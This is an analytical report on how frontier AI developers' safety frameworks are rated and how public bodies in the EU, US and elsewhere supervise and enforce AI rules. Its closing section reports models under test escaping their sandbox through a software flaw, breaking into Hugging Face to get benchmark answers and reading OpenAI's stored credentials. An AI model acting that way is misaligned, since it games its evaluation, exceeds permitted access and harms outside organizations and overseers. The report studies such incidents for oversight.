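Twelve companies published frameworks after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, including Stelling and Murray, scored each framework on 65 criteria. A framework received 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the practice and 100% if it described the practice in exemplary detail. Phrases such as "may consider" lowered the score. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the group's highest score on each criterion would have scored 51% overall. Many of the gaps therefore come from companies' choices rather than missing science.

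The weakest areas included the search for unknown risks, where no company scored above 10%. Seven of the twelve companies also scored 10% or less on the frequency of evaluations, although METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations as common features of such policies.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses more than the frameworks. It covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators, drawing on public documents, test results and a company survey. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the five companies that appear in both assessments.

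| Company | SaferAI, framework score | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks | Future of Life Institute, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

Both assessments put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, but they differ on Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI gave Meta credit for explicit commitments on risk modeling and monitoring, while the institute also counted research and actual practice.

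Neither method measures risk directly. SaferAI's scores show whether a company wrote a commitment down, but not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The institute's experts chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a D- for safety frameworks although neither had published one, and the institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation.

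There is less evidence on whether developers keep their promises, and some of it is discouraging. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing the model and its test results. xAI's draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyber capabilities, and the final framework, released the following month, left the thresholds out. Google DeepMind had said it would update its safety cases through adversarial testing, but later changed this to say it "may" do so if necessary. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported a persistent gap between published frameworks and practice across the industry.

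A company may have good reasons to rewrite its framework, for example if a threshold turns out to be badly designed. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether xAI and Google DeepMind had such reasons for their changes, because neither company clearly justified them. California's requirement that developers publish their reasons for material changes should make such changes easier to judge, though it does not prevent a developer from weakening its framework.

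### Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment

In 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied levels of capability to levels of safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophe unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026.

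Anthropic's main argument was that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the evidence was too ambiguous to persuade governments to act, and that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

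Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and that meeting the old standard by then could have required a pause of several years. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very burdensome measures.

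Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the existing safeguards and adds published reports on overall risk every three to six months and a public list of non-binding safety goals. The company promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong safety argument, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

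Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described a "moving goalpost" at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all of which had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told TIME that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026).

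Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to Anthropic's policy change but came to see it as more honest than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep. They point out that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they object that the company mostly evaluates its own work.

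An open change to a policy is easier to scrutinize than a quiet exception, but a promise that a company drops when keeping it becomes expensive is a poor substitute for regulation. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so changing its voluntary policy does not by itself change what a state can enforce.

### Cosmetic compliance

Legal scholars have long studied compliance programs that exist mainly on paper. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Kimberly Krawiec argued that American law often reduced a company's liability if it had a code of conduct, training and reporting channels, although there was little evidence that these reduced misconduct. Courts and regulators can easily see whether a program exists, but finding out whether it works is expensive. A company can therefore get much of the legal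 benefit by adopting these measures, even if they don't work.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman had described a related process in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). American civil rights law banned employment discrimination but was vague about how employers had to comply. Many employers created equal opportunity offices and written rules, which showed attention to the law without necessarily changing whom they hired or promoted. In later work, Edelman and colleagues found that judges increasingly treated these offices and rules as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

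Edelman thought symbolic structures could sometimes be useful, since the people hired to run them may push for real change. Something similar seems to have happened at Anthropic. Karnofsky believes the old policy gave the company stronger defenses against attempts to extract help with chemical and biological weapons than it would otherwise have had. Researchers prioritized better classifiers because of the policy. The responsible officer then had to coordinate many departments to put the classifiers into the product, keep them cheap enough to run, and deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked.

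The same policy was less useful for security. Karnofsky worries that it drew attention to a few prominent measures against the theft of model weights and away from many small improvements that would have helped more generally. People who find a requirement unreasonable may also try to satisfy its wording rather than its purpose, so stricter rules can produce more paperwork as well as more safety.

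In frontier AI, duties are vague and outsiders can hardly observe results, which are the conditions that worried Krawiec and Edelman. In SaferAI's ratings, 24 of the 65 top scores went to companies other than the five leading developers. Those companies may have better practices, or they may find it easier to promise a great deal because they face less pressure to carry it out.

### Signs a supervisor could look for

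Evidence is useful if a careful developer is much more likely to have it than a careless one. Suppose that half of all developers are careful, that all the careful ones have a written release policy and that 95% of the careless ones do too. Finding the policy raises the probability that a developer is careful from 50% to only 51%. Now suppose that 60% of careful developers have delayed a release because of a safety test, but only 10% of careless ones have. Finding such a delay raises the probability to 86%, and finding none lowers it to 31%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a supervisor should look for actions that require a developer to give something up.

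| Easy to produce | Harder to fake | Why it could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A release policy | A release that the company delayed, restricted or canceled after a test | The product may have been late for other reasons |
| A list of safeguards | A safeguard that failed a test, with the repair and the new result | Weak tests find few failures |
| A responsible officer | Money and staff actually provided, and decisions the officer blocked | A large budget can pay for more documents |
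| A capability threshold | A threshold with a date before the test, and reasons for every later change | The company may have set it too high to matter |
| A reporting channel | Internal warnings, and what managers did about them | Few warnings may mean few problems or frightened staff |

OpenAI's framework shows why the officer's or committee's actual power matters. Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews evidence and recommends what to do, but the company's leaders can decide without the group. A supervisor could ask how often they have done so and what happened next.

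Public goals need similar care. One of Anthropic's goals was to launch ambitious security research projects. In April 2026 it reported that it had launched them and replaced the goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. This was sensible because starting a project takes much less work than finishing it and doesn't by itself make a model harder to steal.

Courts have also considered what a company knew, not only whether it formally complied. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes cases in which following industry standards did not protect manufacturers from punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. One manufacturer had resisted safer designs to save money, and another knew of a remaining danger but neither warned people nor fixed it. The equivalent evidence against an AI developer would be that an internal test revealed a serious weakness and the developer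 released the system without fixing it or warning anyone.

It would be better for supervisors to pick one release without notice and trace it from the first test results to the final decision than to count delays or failed tests. If supervisors counted those, companies would soon learn to supply them. The supervisor could ask who saw the results, what they changed, how much the change cost and what result would have stopped the release. A company that made the decision carefully should be able to answer from records it kept at the time.

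## Public bodies that oversee AI

A supervisor tracing an AI release from the first test results to the final decision needs a legal right to see the company's records, staff who can understand them, a secure budget, and enough independence to act on unwelcome findings. Governments have given this work to very different kinds of public body, and most of these bodies lack at least one of those things.

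### Four designs

In theory, the simplest design is a central AI authority with power over every developer and every use. A country can instead leave AI to the regulators that already supervise fields such as banking and medical devices, and set up a way for them to coordinate. It can rely on an attorney general, the government's chief lawyer, to sue companies that break the law. It can also fund a technical institute that tests models and writes standards but cannot order anyone to follow them.

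| Design | Powers | Expertise | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central AI authority | Potentially broad, including inspections, orders and fines | Strong on AI, weaker on particular industries | Depends on appointments and budget; a single target for pressure | High at first, because everything is new |
| Sector regulators | Whatever they already have, which varies | Strong on their industry, often weak on AI | Often well established, though some are close to their industry | Low to set up, but each needs AI specialists |
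| Attorney general | Can investigate and sue, but seldom supervises day to day | Legal; hires technical experts for a case | Separate from the industry, but often an elected politician | Low until there is a large lawsuit |
| Technical institute | Only what companies agree to | Strongest on testing | Needs companies' cooperation; the government can change its mission | Moderate, mostly for scarce specialists |

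Suppose a new model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. If the developer let a technical institute test the model, the institute might discover this before any other public body, but it could only warn people. A central authority could order the developer to fix the problem. A banking regulator could make banks strengthen their defenses but would have no power over the developer. An attorney general could sue if the developer had broken a law, though quite possibly not until after the first break-in.

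### Who supervises what in the EU

The EU puts a central authority, the AI Office, in charge of models and leaves most uses of AI to national regulators. The AI Office's powers to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026 (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

Three other EU bodies advise and coordinate. The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states. The Scientific Panel consists of independent experts, who can alert the AI Office to a model that may pose systemic risks. The Advisory Forum represents companies and civil society. None of the three can investigate or fine a company. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they are still deciding how to work. In November 2026 the Board endorsed rules for electing its chair to a two-year term, and the Forum elected two co-chairs, one from a digital rights group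 and one from a Portuguese AI company.

According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), every member state must designate notifying authorities and market surveillance authorities. Notifying authorities oversee the bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before sale. Which market surveillance authority is responsible depends on the product and the user.

| What needs supervision | Who supervises it |
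|---|---|
| General-purpose models | AI Office |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | Normally the authority that already supervises the product |
| A bank's credit-scoring system | Normally the national financial supervisor |
| High-risk AI for policing, migration control and courts | A data protection authority, or another body under equivalent conditions |
| Hiring and education tools | A market surveillance authority that each state chooses |
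| AI systems that EU institutions use | European Data Protection Supervisor |

*Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level* (2024) gives the rule for products and notes that states may depart from it in appropriate circumstances. The *EU AI Act Member States responsibilities infographic* (2024) from artificialintelligenceact.eu describes the roles of financial and data protection authorities.

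The European Commission's *Recital 153* lets states choose any kind of public entity to oversee AI, and their choices vary. Cyprus gave its Commissioner of Communications all the main roles, while Finland spread them among existing authorities, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Ireland designated about 15 authorities, according to Euronews (2025). Germany's draft law would make the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy, the main authority but not the only one.

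This division follows existing expertise, but a single fault can easily involve both the AI Office and a national authority. If a hiring tool is biased because of the model it is built on, the national authority that supervises the vendor needs evidence from the model's developer, which the AI Office supervises. The AI Act lets the national authority ask the Office for help and gives the Office 30 days to supply the relevant information. That should work if the national authority suspects the model, but its staff would need to know enough about AI to tell a fault in the model from one that the vendor introduced.

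### How many people enforce the AI Act

When the AI Office gained its new powers, the unit responsible for using them on the most advanced models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The whole Office is larger, but much of it does other work, such as promoting AI in European industry.

If a thorough evaluation of one model takes four people three months, the unit's 36 people could evaluate about 36 models a year, working on nothing else. But they also have to read risk reports, follow up incidents and answer complaints. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies within a month of gaining its powers. Some of these companies release several models a year.

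AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase the number of officials working on the Act from 36 to 160 by 2030. The Czech site expects enforcement to be selective and to depend mostly on complaints until the team grows. If each official cost €150,000 a year including overheads, 160 would cost €24 million a year, a small fraction of the price of training one leading model. Recruitment would probably be harder than funding, because developers want the same people and can pay them much more.

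More staff would also let the Office check what companies tell it. In an open letter summarized by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups argue that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

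Member states have been slower than the Commission. They had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. By March 2026, the Commission had listed a single point of contact, the authority that the public and other governments should approach first, for only eight of the 27 states.

CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* gives a much larger number, but the law firm took it from a list of all the authorities that states had notified, which may include regulators of banks, insurance, data protection and elections. Two thousand authorities would be an average of 74 per country, so a state can have dozens of bodies with some responsibility for AI and still not have told the Commission which one to contact.

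The European Commission can start legal proceedings against states that fail to designate authorities, according to its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. The postponement of the high-risk duties to December 2027 gives these states more time. But a new authority will not be competent on the day the duties begin unless it has already recruited and trained staff.

### Attorneys general and other state bodies

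American states rely mainly on their attorneys general, who can sue under the AI laws of California, New York, Illinois, Texas and Colorado. These offices have a lot of experience with consumer protection and with fighting large companies. But they normally sue only after a suspected violation, and because they also handle matters such as opioid cases and rental fraud, they are unlikely to employ many people who can evaluate a frontier model.

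California and Illinois also give their emergency agencies a role. Developers in California report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. Illinois lets its emergency management agency and attorney general read the annual audit reports, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis that compares several states' proposals. Emergency agencies know how to coordinate hospitals, police and utilities in a disaster, which would be useful if a model had helped someone attack a power grid, but this gives them no particular skill in judging the quality of a developer's tests.

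New York has moved closer to having a specialist regulator. The RAISE Act creates an office for frontier AI in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers and has enforced its own cybersecurity rules since 2017. The office will oversee large developers' disclosures and report annually, and the attorney general will bring any lawsuits. The office will start with no record in AI, but the department's staff are used to examining reluctant companies.

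### The federal center and the proposed safety board

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal technical institute within NIST, tests models in cooperation with developers and writes voluntary guidance. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that CAISI cannot require companies to report incidents and has no mandate to enforce such reporting. In 2025 the government redirected it toward standards and innovation, and its evaluations now focus on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks.

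Developers may share more with an institute that cannot punish them than with one that can. But they can also stop cooperating, and an administration can change the institute's mission without asking Congress. A bill by Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell would establish the center in law but keep its testing standards voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

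Other proposals from 2026 would go further.

| Proposal | Who would set the standards | How the government would enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft | CAISI, for voluntary standards and for auditors | CAISI licenses auditors and refers cases to the Attorney General |
| Schatz–Warner bill | A permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | Penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day |
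| Cantwell's framework | NIST | Independent audits before release; penalties still undecided |
| Sanders's bill | A new Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence | The department would police the industry and a permanent ban on superintelligence |

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced their bill on 24 September 2026, according to Mills. The board would write enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to prepare safety plans, report incidents, and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Five days later, Warner tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked it. He objected that the bill gave the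 board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges".

Cantwell's proposal is close to the Schatz–Warner bill in substance but would use an existing agency. *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) calls for NIST's experts to develop standards with other agencies. This would probably be faster than creating a board, but it might damage NIST's relationship with companies, which have been willing to work with it partly because its guidance is voluntary. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's plan, the only one of the four that would create a whole department.

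The chances of a mandatory system have improved since Cruz's objection. Uuk reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, so Cantwell could again chair the committee that Cruz leads now. Supporters would have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins in January. When asked in September why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, President Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people," and he could veto a bill that Congress passes.

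### The UK, South Korea, China and Brazil

The UK relies on existing regulators to oversee AI, such as those for finance, communications and data protection, which coordinate through a joint forum. Its AI Security Institute has some of the strongest technical staff of any government, but it tests companies' models with the companies' agreement. The government therefore has good information about frontier models, but no regulator can act on all of it.

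In South Korea, the Ministry of Science and ICT is the main authority under the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. The ministry both enforces the law and promotes the country's AI industry, and the maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000. In China, the Cyberspace Administration leads oversight alongside several ministries. It has strong powers over companies, including security assessments before some public launches, but the courts and the press can do little to check how it uses those powers.

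Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. The bill would have the data protection authority coordinate a network of sector regulators. This resembles the EU system at the national level, except that one body would clearly be in charge of settling overlaps.

### One agency or many?

In an essay that the California committee quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes modeling AI regulation on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The main argument for a single agency is that people who can evaluate advanced AI are scarce. If ten sector regulators each hired five such people but needed them only a quarter of the time, one shared team of about 13 could do the same work as the 50. Companies would also have a single place to report a dangerous fault, and the agency could notice when the same model was causing trouble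 in both banks and hospitals.

The argument against a central AI agency is that harm depends on where a company uses AI, and one agency cannot know every industry well. An expert on language models may not know which errors a radiologist would catch or how a lender normally treats seasonal income. A new agency might also duplicate the work of existing regulators, and if it made mistakes, fewer other bodies would be in a position to notice.

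Testing one frontier model can require several kinds of knowledge. An aide to Cantwell's committee told Roll Call that testing whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons may require national security expertise. Outside specialists might be suited to testing whether AI agents deceive their operators.

The EU's division of work seems a sensible answer to both arguments in principle. A model's abilities are largely the same wherever people use it, so one central team can study them for everyone. The effects of a credit-scoring tool depend on lending practice, so the financial supervisor should examine them with that team's help. But the central team is too small, since 36 staff can hardly evaluate the leading models and also advise many national authorities.

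### Capture by the industry

A captured regulator puts the interests of the industry it supervises ahead of the public's. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was the usual result of regulation, because a rule can be worth a lot of money to one company while costing each member of the public very little. Capture can happen without bribes, because officials who depend on companies for information, and who may want to work there later, can gradually come to see problems as the companies do.

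AI regulators face both pressures. Most people who have built frontier models have worked for one of a few developers, and those developers know the most about their own systems. A coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), whose signatories include Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urged the Senate to have the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. Schatz made the same case by asking whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their shareholders.

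Government standards are less open to abuse than self-regulation, but regulators still depend on the companies they oversee. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, congressional investigators concluded that this arrangement had weakened the agency's oversight. An AI agency that delegated work in the same way could have the same problem sooner, because it would start with fewer experts of its own.

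Charging the industry fees is one way to pay for more officials. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. If eight developers equally shared the €24 million annual cost of 160 European officials, each would pay €3 million. Legislators under pressure from lobbyists would find it harder to underfund a regulator financed this way. But the regulator can become dependent on the companies if they can bargain over fees or move to a cheaper jurisdiction, so the law should fix the formula and require companies to pay however strict the regulator is.

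Cooling-off periods bar officials from joining companies they supervised until a year or two after they leave office. Two years is a long time to be away from frontier AI research, so some of the best candidates might refuse to join the government. Paying former officials during the ban would help. Mehta suggests a less restrictive rule for expert groups that respond to reports of dangerous capabilities. Developers' staff could serve in rotation but would have to withdraw from cases where they had a conflict of interest.

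The EU sets only a general standard for members of its national authorities, who must "refrain from any action incompatible with their duties", according to the text of Article 70 reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX. National rules therefore mostly determine whether an official may negotiate a job with a developer while reviewing its model.

### Misuse by the government

A regulator can also be too obedient to the politicians above it. It might delay a product because the developer's owner had criticized the president, or overlook a fault at a company that had donated to the president's campaign. Such favors and threats matter more when the regulator has stronger powers.

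The Commerce Department's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 shows why this worries people who support regulation. The department ordered Anthropic to immediately suspend access to two of its models for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's office says the department cited an undisclosed national security concern, later described as a narrow "jailbreak", or way around a model's safeguards. In August, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards for judging a model's risk, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

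The concern about the model may have been justified, but outsiders could not tell. The department had not given its reasons, and American export control law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules on public procedure and judicial review. Warner's bill would place the AI Safety Board in the same department, so Cruz's complaint about too much authority there is reasonable, even though he has often opposed AI regulation.

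Favoritism would be easier to see if a regulator published the reasons for its decisions. A regulator that blocked one company's model for a weakness it had tolerated in a competitor's would have to explain the difference. Some evidence, such as instructions for getting past a safeguard, would have to stay secret, but the regulator could give it to the company and a court and publish a summary. Publishing reasons would also help prevent capture by the industry, because the regulator would have to explain a decision to do nothing about a dangerous model.

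Judicial review lets a company challenge an order before a judge who does not work for the regulator. But a rich developer can use the courts to delay an order it dislikes. One compromise is to let urgent orders take effect at once but expire after a few weeks unless a court confirms them. The judge would decide only whether the regulator had evidence for its view and had treated the company fairly, not how dangerous the model was.

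Fixed terms and appointments by more than one politician also make a regulator harder to control, though elections can still influence it. Mehta gives an example from finance, where American officials tightened the framework for designating important institutions in 2023 and then in 2026 proposed reversing part of that change.

### Why California dropped its commission

The version of SB 813 that California's legislature considered in June 2026 would have created an Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. The governor would have appointed five of its seven members: one from a larger AI business, one from a smaller one, an academic, a representative of civil society and a representative of workers. The attorney general and the president of the state accountancy board, or people they chose, would have taken the other two seats. The commission's main job would have been to write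 standards for AI auditors, covering both minimum compliance with state law and a higher level of safety.

On 24 August, the legislature removed the commission and the provisions for the state to develop those standards. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed the removal in a letter the next day. The letter did not give the legislature's reasons, but the legislature was most likely responding to objections that the committee had recorded in July.

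The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the commission's seven members could not have the expertise to set standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It preferred established standards organizations, which bring together thousands of specialists over many years. In response, the committee suggested more staff or working groups. The Chamber's objection is not a very strong argument against having a commission at all, since the five commissioners who run the US Securities and Exchange Commission also rely on staff to understand the companies they oversee. Standards organizations also take years to write standards, and companies often supply many of their experts.

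The Chamber's second objection was better. The bill did not make clear whether the standards would be advisory or in practice mandatory. It also did not specify whether the commission had to publish drafts, take comments and defend its decisions in court, as California agencies normally must when making regulations. The committee suggested applying that process to the final standards, which would have answered most of the objection but slowed the commission.

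Supporters worried about political control, too. Encode, an AI safety group, wanted the legislature to share the power to make appointments so that no branch of government had undue influence. The bill's author, Jerry McNerney, agreed to give the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee one appointment each. There was also some risk of duplication, because another bill proposed an e-Safety Advisory Commission that would have taken over the work if both had passed.

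The amended bill gave an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, the job of approving independent verification organizations, the private bodies that would assess AI systems. This avoided the cost of a new commission and arguments over who would sit on it. But the bill still made an audit relevant in a lawsuit if the auditor had followed an "identified" standard. The Business Software Alliance objected that the bill did not specify who identifies these standards or how. A commission with a clear procedure for identifying standards could have resolved this objection.

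## How supervisors learn of problems and intervene

A supervisor can learn of problems by questioning the company, testing the model itself, requiring the company to report accidents, or hearing from someone who works there. The EU has the most complete legal powers for this. In July 2026, twelve days before those powers took effect, OpenAI disclosed an incident that showed how much supervisors still depend on companies to notice and report problems.

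### A case under the EU's powers

If the AI Office suspected that a developer had released a model with weak safeguards against hacking, it would normally begin by talking to the developer. The European Commission calls such technical discussions a "first tool of choice", and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* reports that the Office will use its formal powers if discussion is not enough.

The first formal step is a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. The Office might ask for the developer's test results and the record of who approved the release. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing, as Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, and for giving an incomplete or misleading answer. If the company doesn't reply, the Commission can instead send another request, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques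 de sécurité*, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

If the documents do not settle the matter, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this evaluation to include access to the source code, the model's weights and the computers it runs on, up to everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logs that would record the evaluators' work, so the developer cannot study the tests and prepare its next model for them. It can appoint outside experts but must consider whether they had contracts with any AI provider in the previous 12 months, which may rule out some of the people who know most about testing these models.

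Under Article 93, the Commission can then order the developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the developer offers to fix the safeguards, the Commission can make the offer binding and take no further action. The Commission can reopen a case if the developer breaks its promise or turns out to have supplied misleading information.

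Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages. The developer can see the documents behind the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. A few of its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each information request or other investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years plus any time in court.

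This process could take too long if a model is already dangerous. The implementing regulation therefore lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission needs only initial evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to people's health.

### The enforcement pyramid

The order of these steps resembles the pyramid of options that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed for regulators in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The regulator starts at the base with persuasion, which should resolve most cases. If the company does not cooperate, the regulator moves up through warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties, and finally revokes the company's license. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. For AI models in the EU, the equivalent of losing a license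 is withdrawal from the market.

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to start with persuasion because it is cheap and because many companies obey the law out of conviction or concern for their reputation. If a regulator treats those companies as criminals, they start hiding information and fighting every decision. But persuasion alone will fail with companies that comply only when it is profitable. It works on them too when it is backed by the threat of harsher measures.

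Suppose a developer would have to spend €100 million to fix the weak safeguards, mostly in delayed sales, and would pay a €600 million fine if the AI Office pursued the case to the end. A developer that cares only about money will fix them if it thinks the chance of a fine is higher than one in six. If it puts the chance at one in ten, the expected fine is €60 million and it will take the risk.

The theory therefore works only if the regulator can tell a company that is cooperating from one that is stalling, and if companies believe the regulator will escalate. A single drastic sanction is not enough because, as Ayres and Braithwaite observed, it is often politically impossible to use, and companies know this. They also assumed that the regulator and the company would deal with each other repeatedly, so that a company could benefit later from cooperating now. To stop the regulator from quietly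 going easy on the industry, they wanted public interest groups to have access to the same information as the regulator and a real role in the process.

The AI Office has a good range of sanctions and deals repeatedly with the same few developers, but its most severe threats are less credible. Withdrawing a popular model would disrupt thousands of European businesses that use it and would probably anger the US government. A recall would not work for open-weight models. A fine is a more credible threat, though the Office's small enforcement team could pursue only a few cases at once.

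The EU gives outsiders a limited role. If a company that builds on a model complains about it and the Commission opens proceedings, the company can comment before the Commission closes them. The implementing regulation does not give this right to, for example, an organization that the model has hacked.

Starting at the base of the pyramid also makes more sense for a fault that worsens slowly than for one that could cause a disaster within hours. The EU provides for interim measures in the second case, but the Office can order them only if it knows about the danger.

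### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym (OpenAI, 2026). To measure the models' full ability, it had made them less likely to refuse and had left out the classifiers that normally block dangerous activity. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models could install software packages through an intermediary program. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used the flaw to reach the internet. They then guessed that Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, might have the answers to the benchmark, and broke into its servers to get them.

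The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool OpenAI used to detect intruders.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
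|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and using an improvised message board | Some OpenAI staff |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board; they let the evaluation continue | Some OpenAI staff |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | The public, but not whose agent it was |
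| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI published the warnings from May and June | The public |

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone told it who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The AI Office seems to have found out shortly before the public did. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that both companies had informed it of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public". (In Anthropic's separate incident, a model under test gained access to three outside organizations.) The official's statement is hard to reconcile with Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a blog post, unless the Office knew and Parliament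 did not. The notice came too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, whose own security team had to stop it.

A report would have been most useful on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff decided that the evaluation could continue. The company later wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A supervisor who had heard about the message board that day could have asked why agents that were supposed to have no internet access were reaching the internet. But laws on incident reporting generally apply only once serious harm has happened, so a supervisor would probably not have heard about it.

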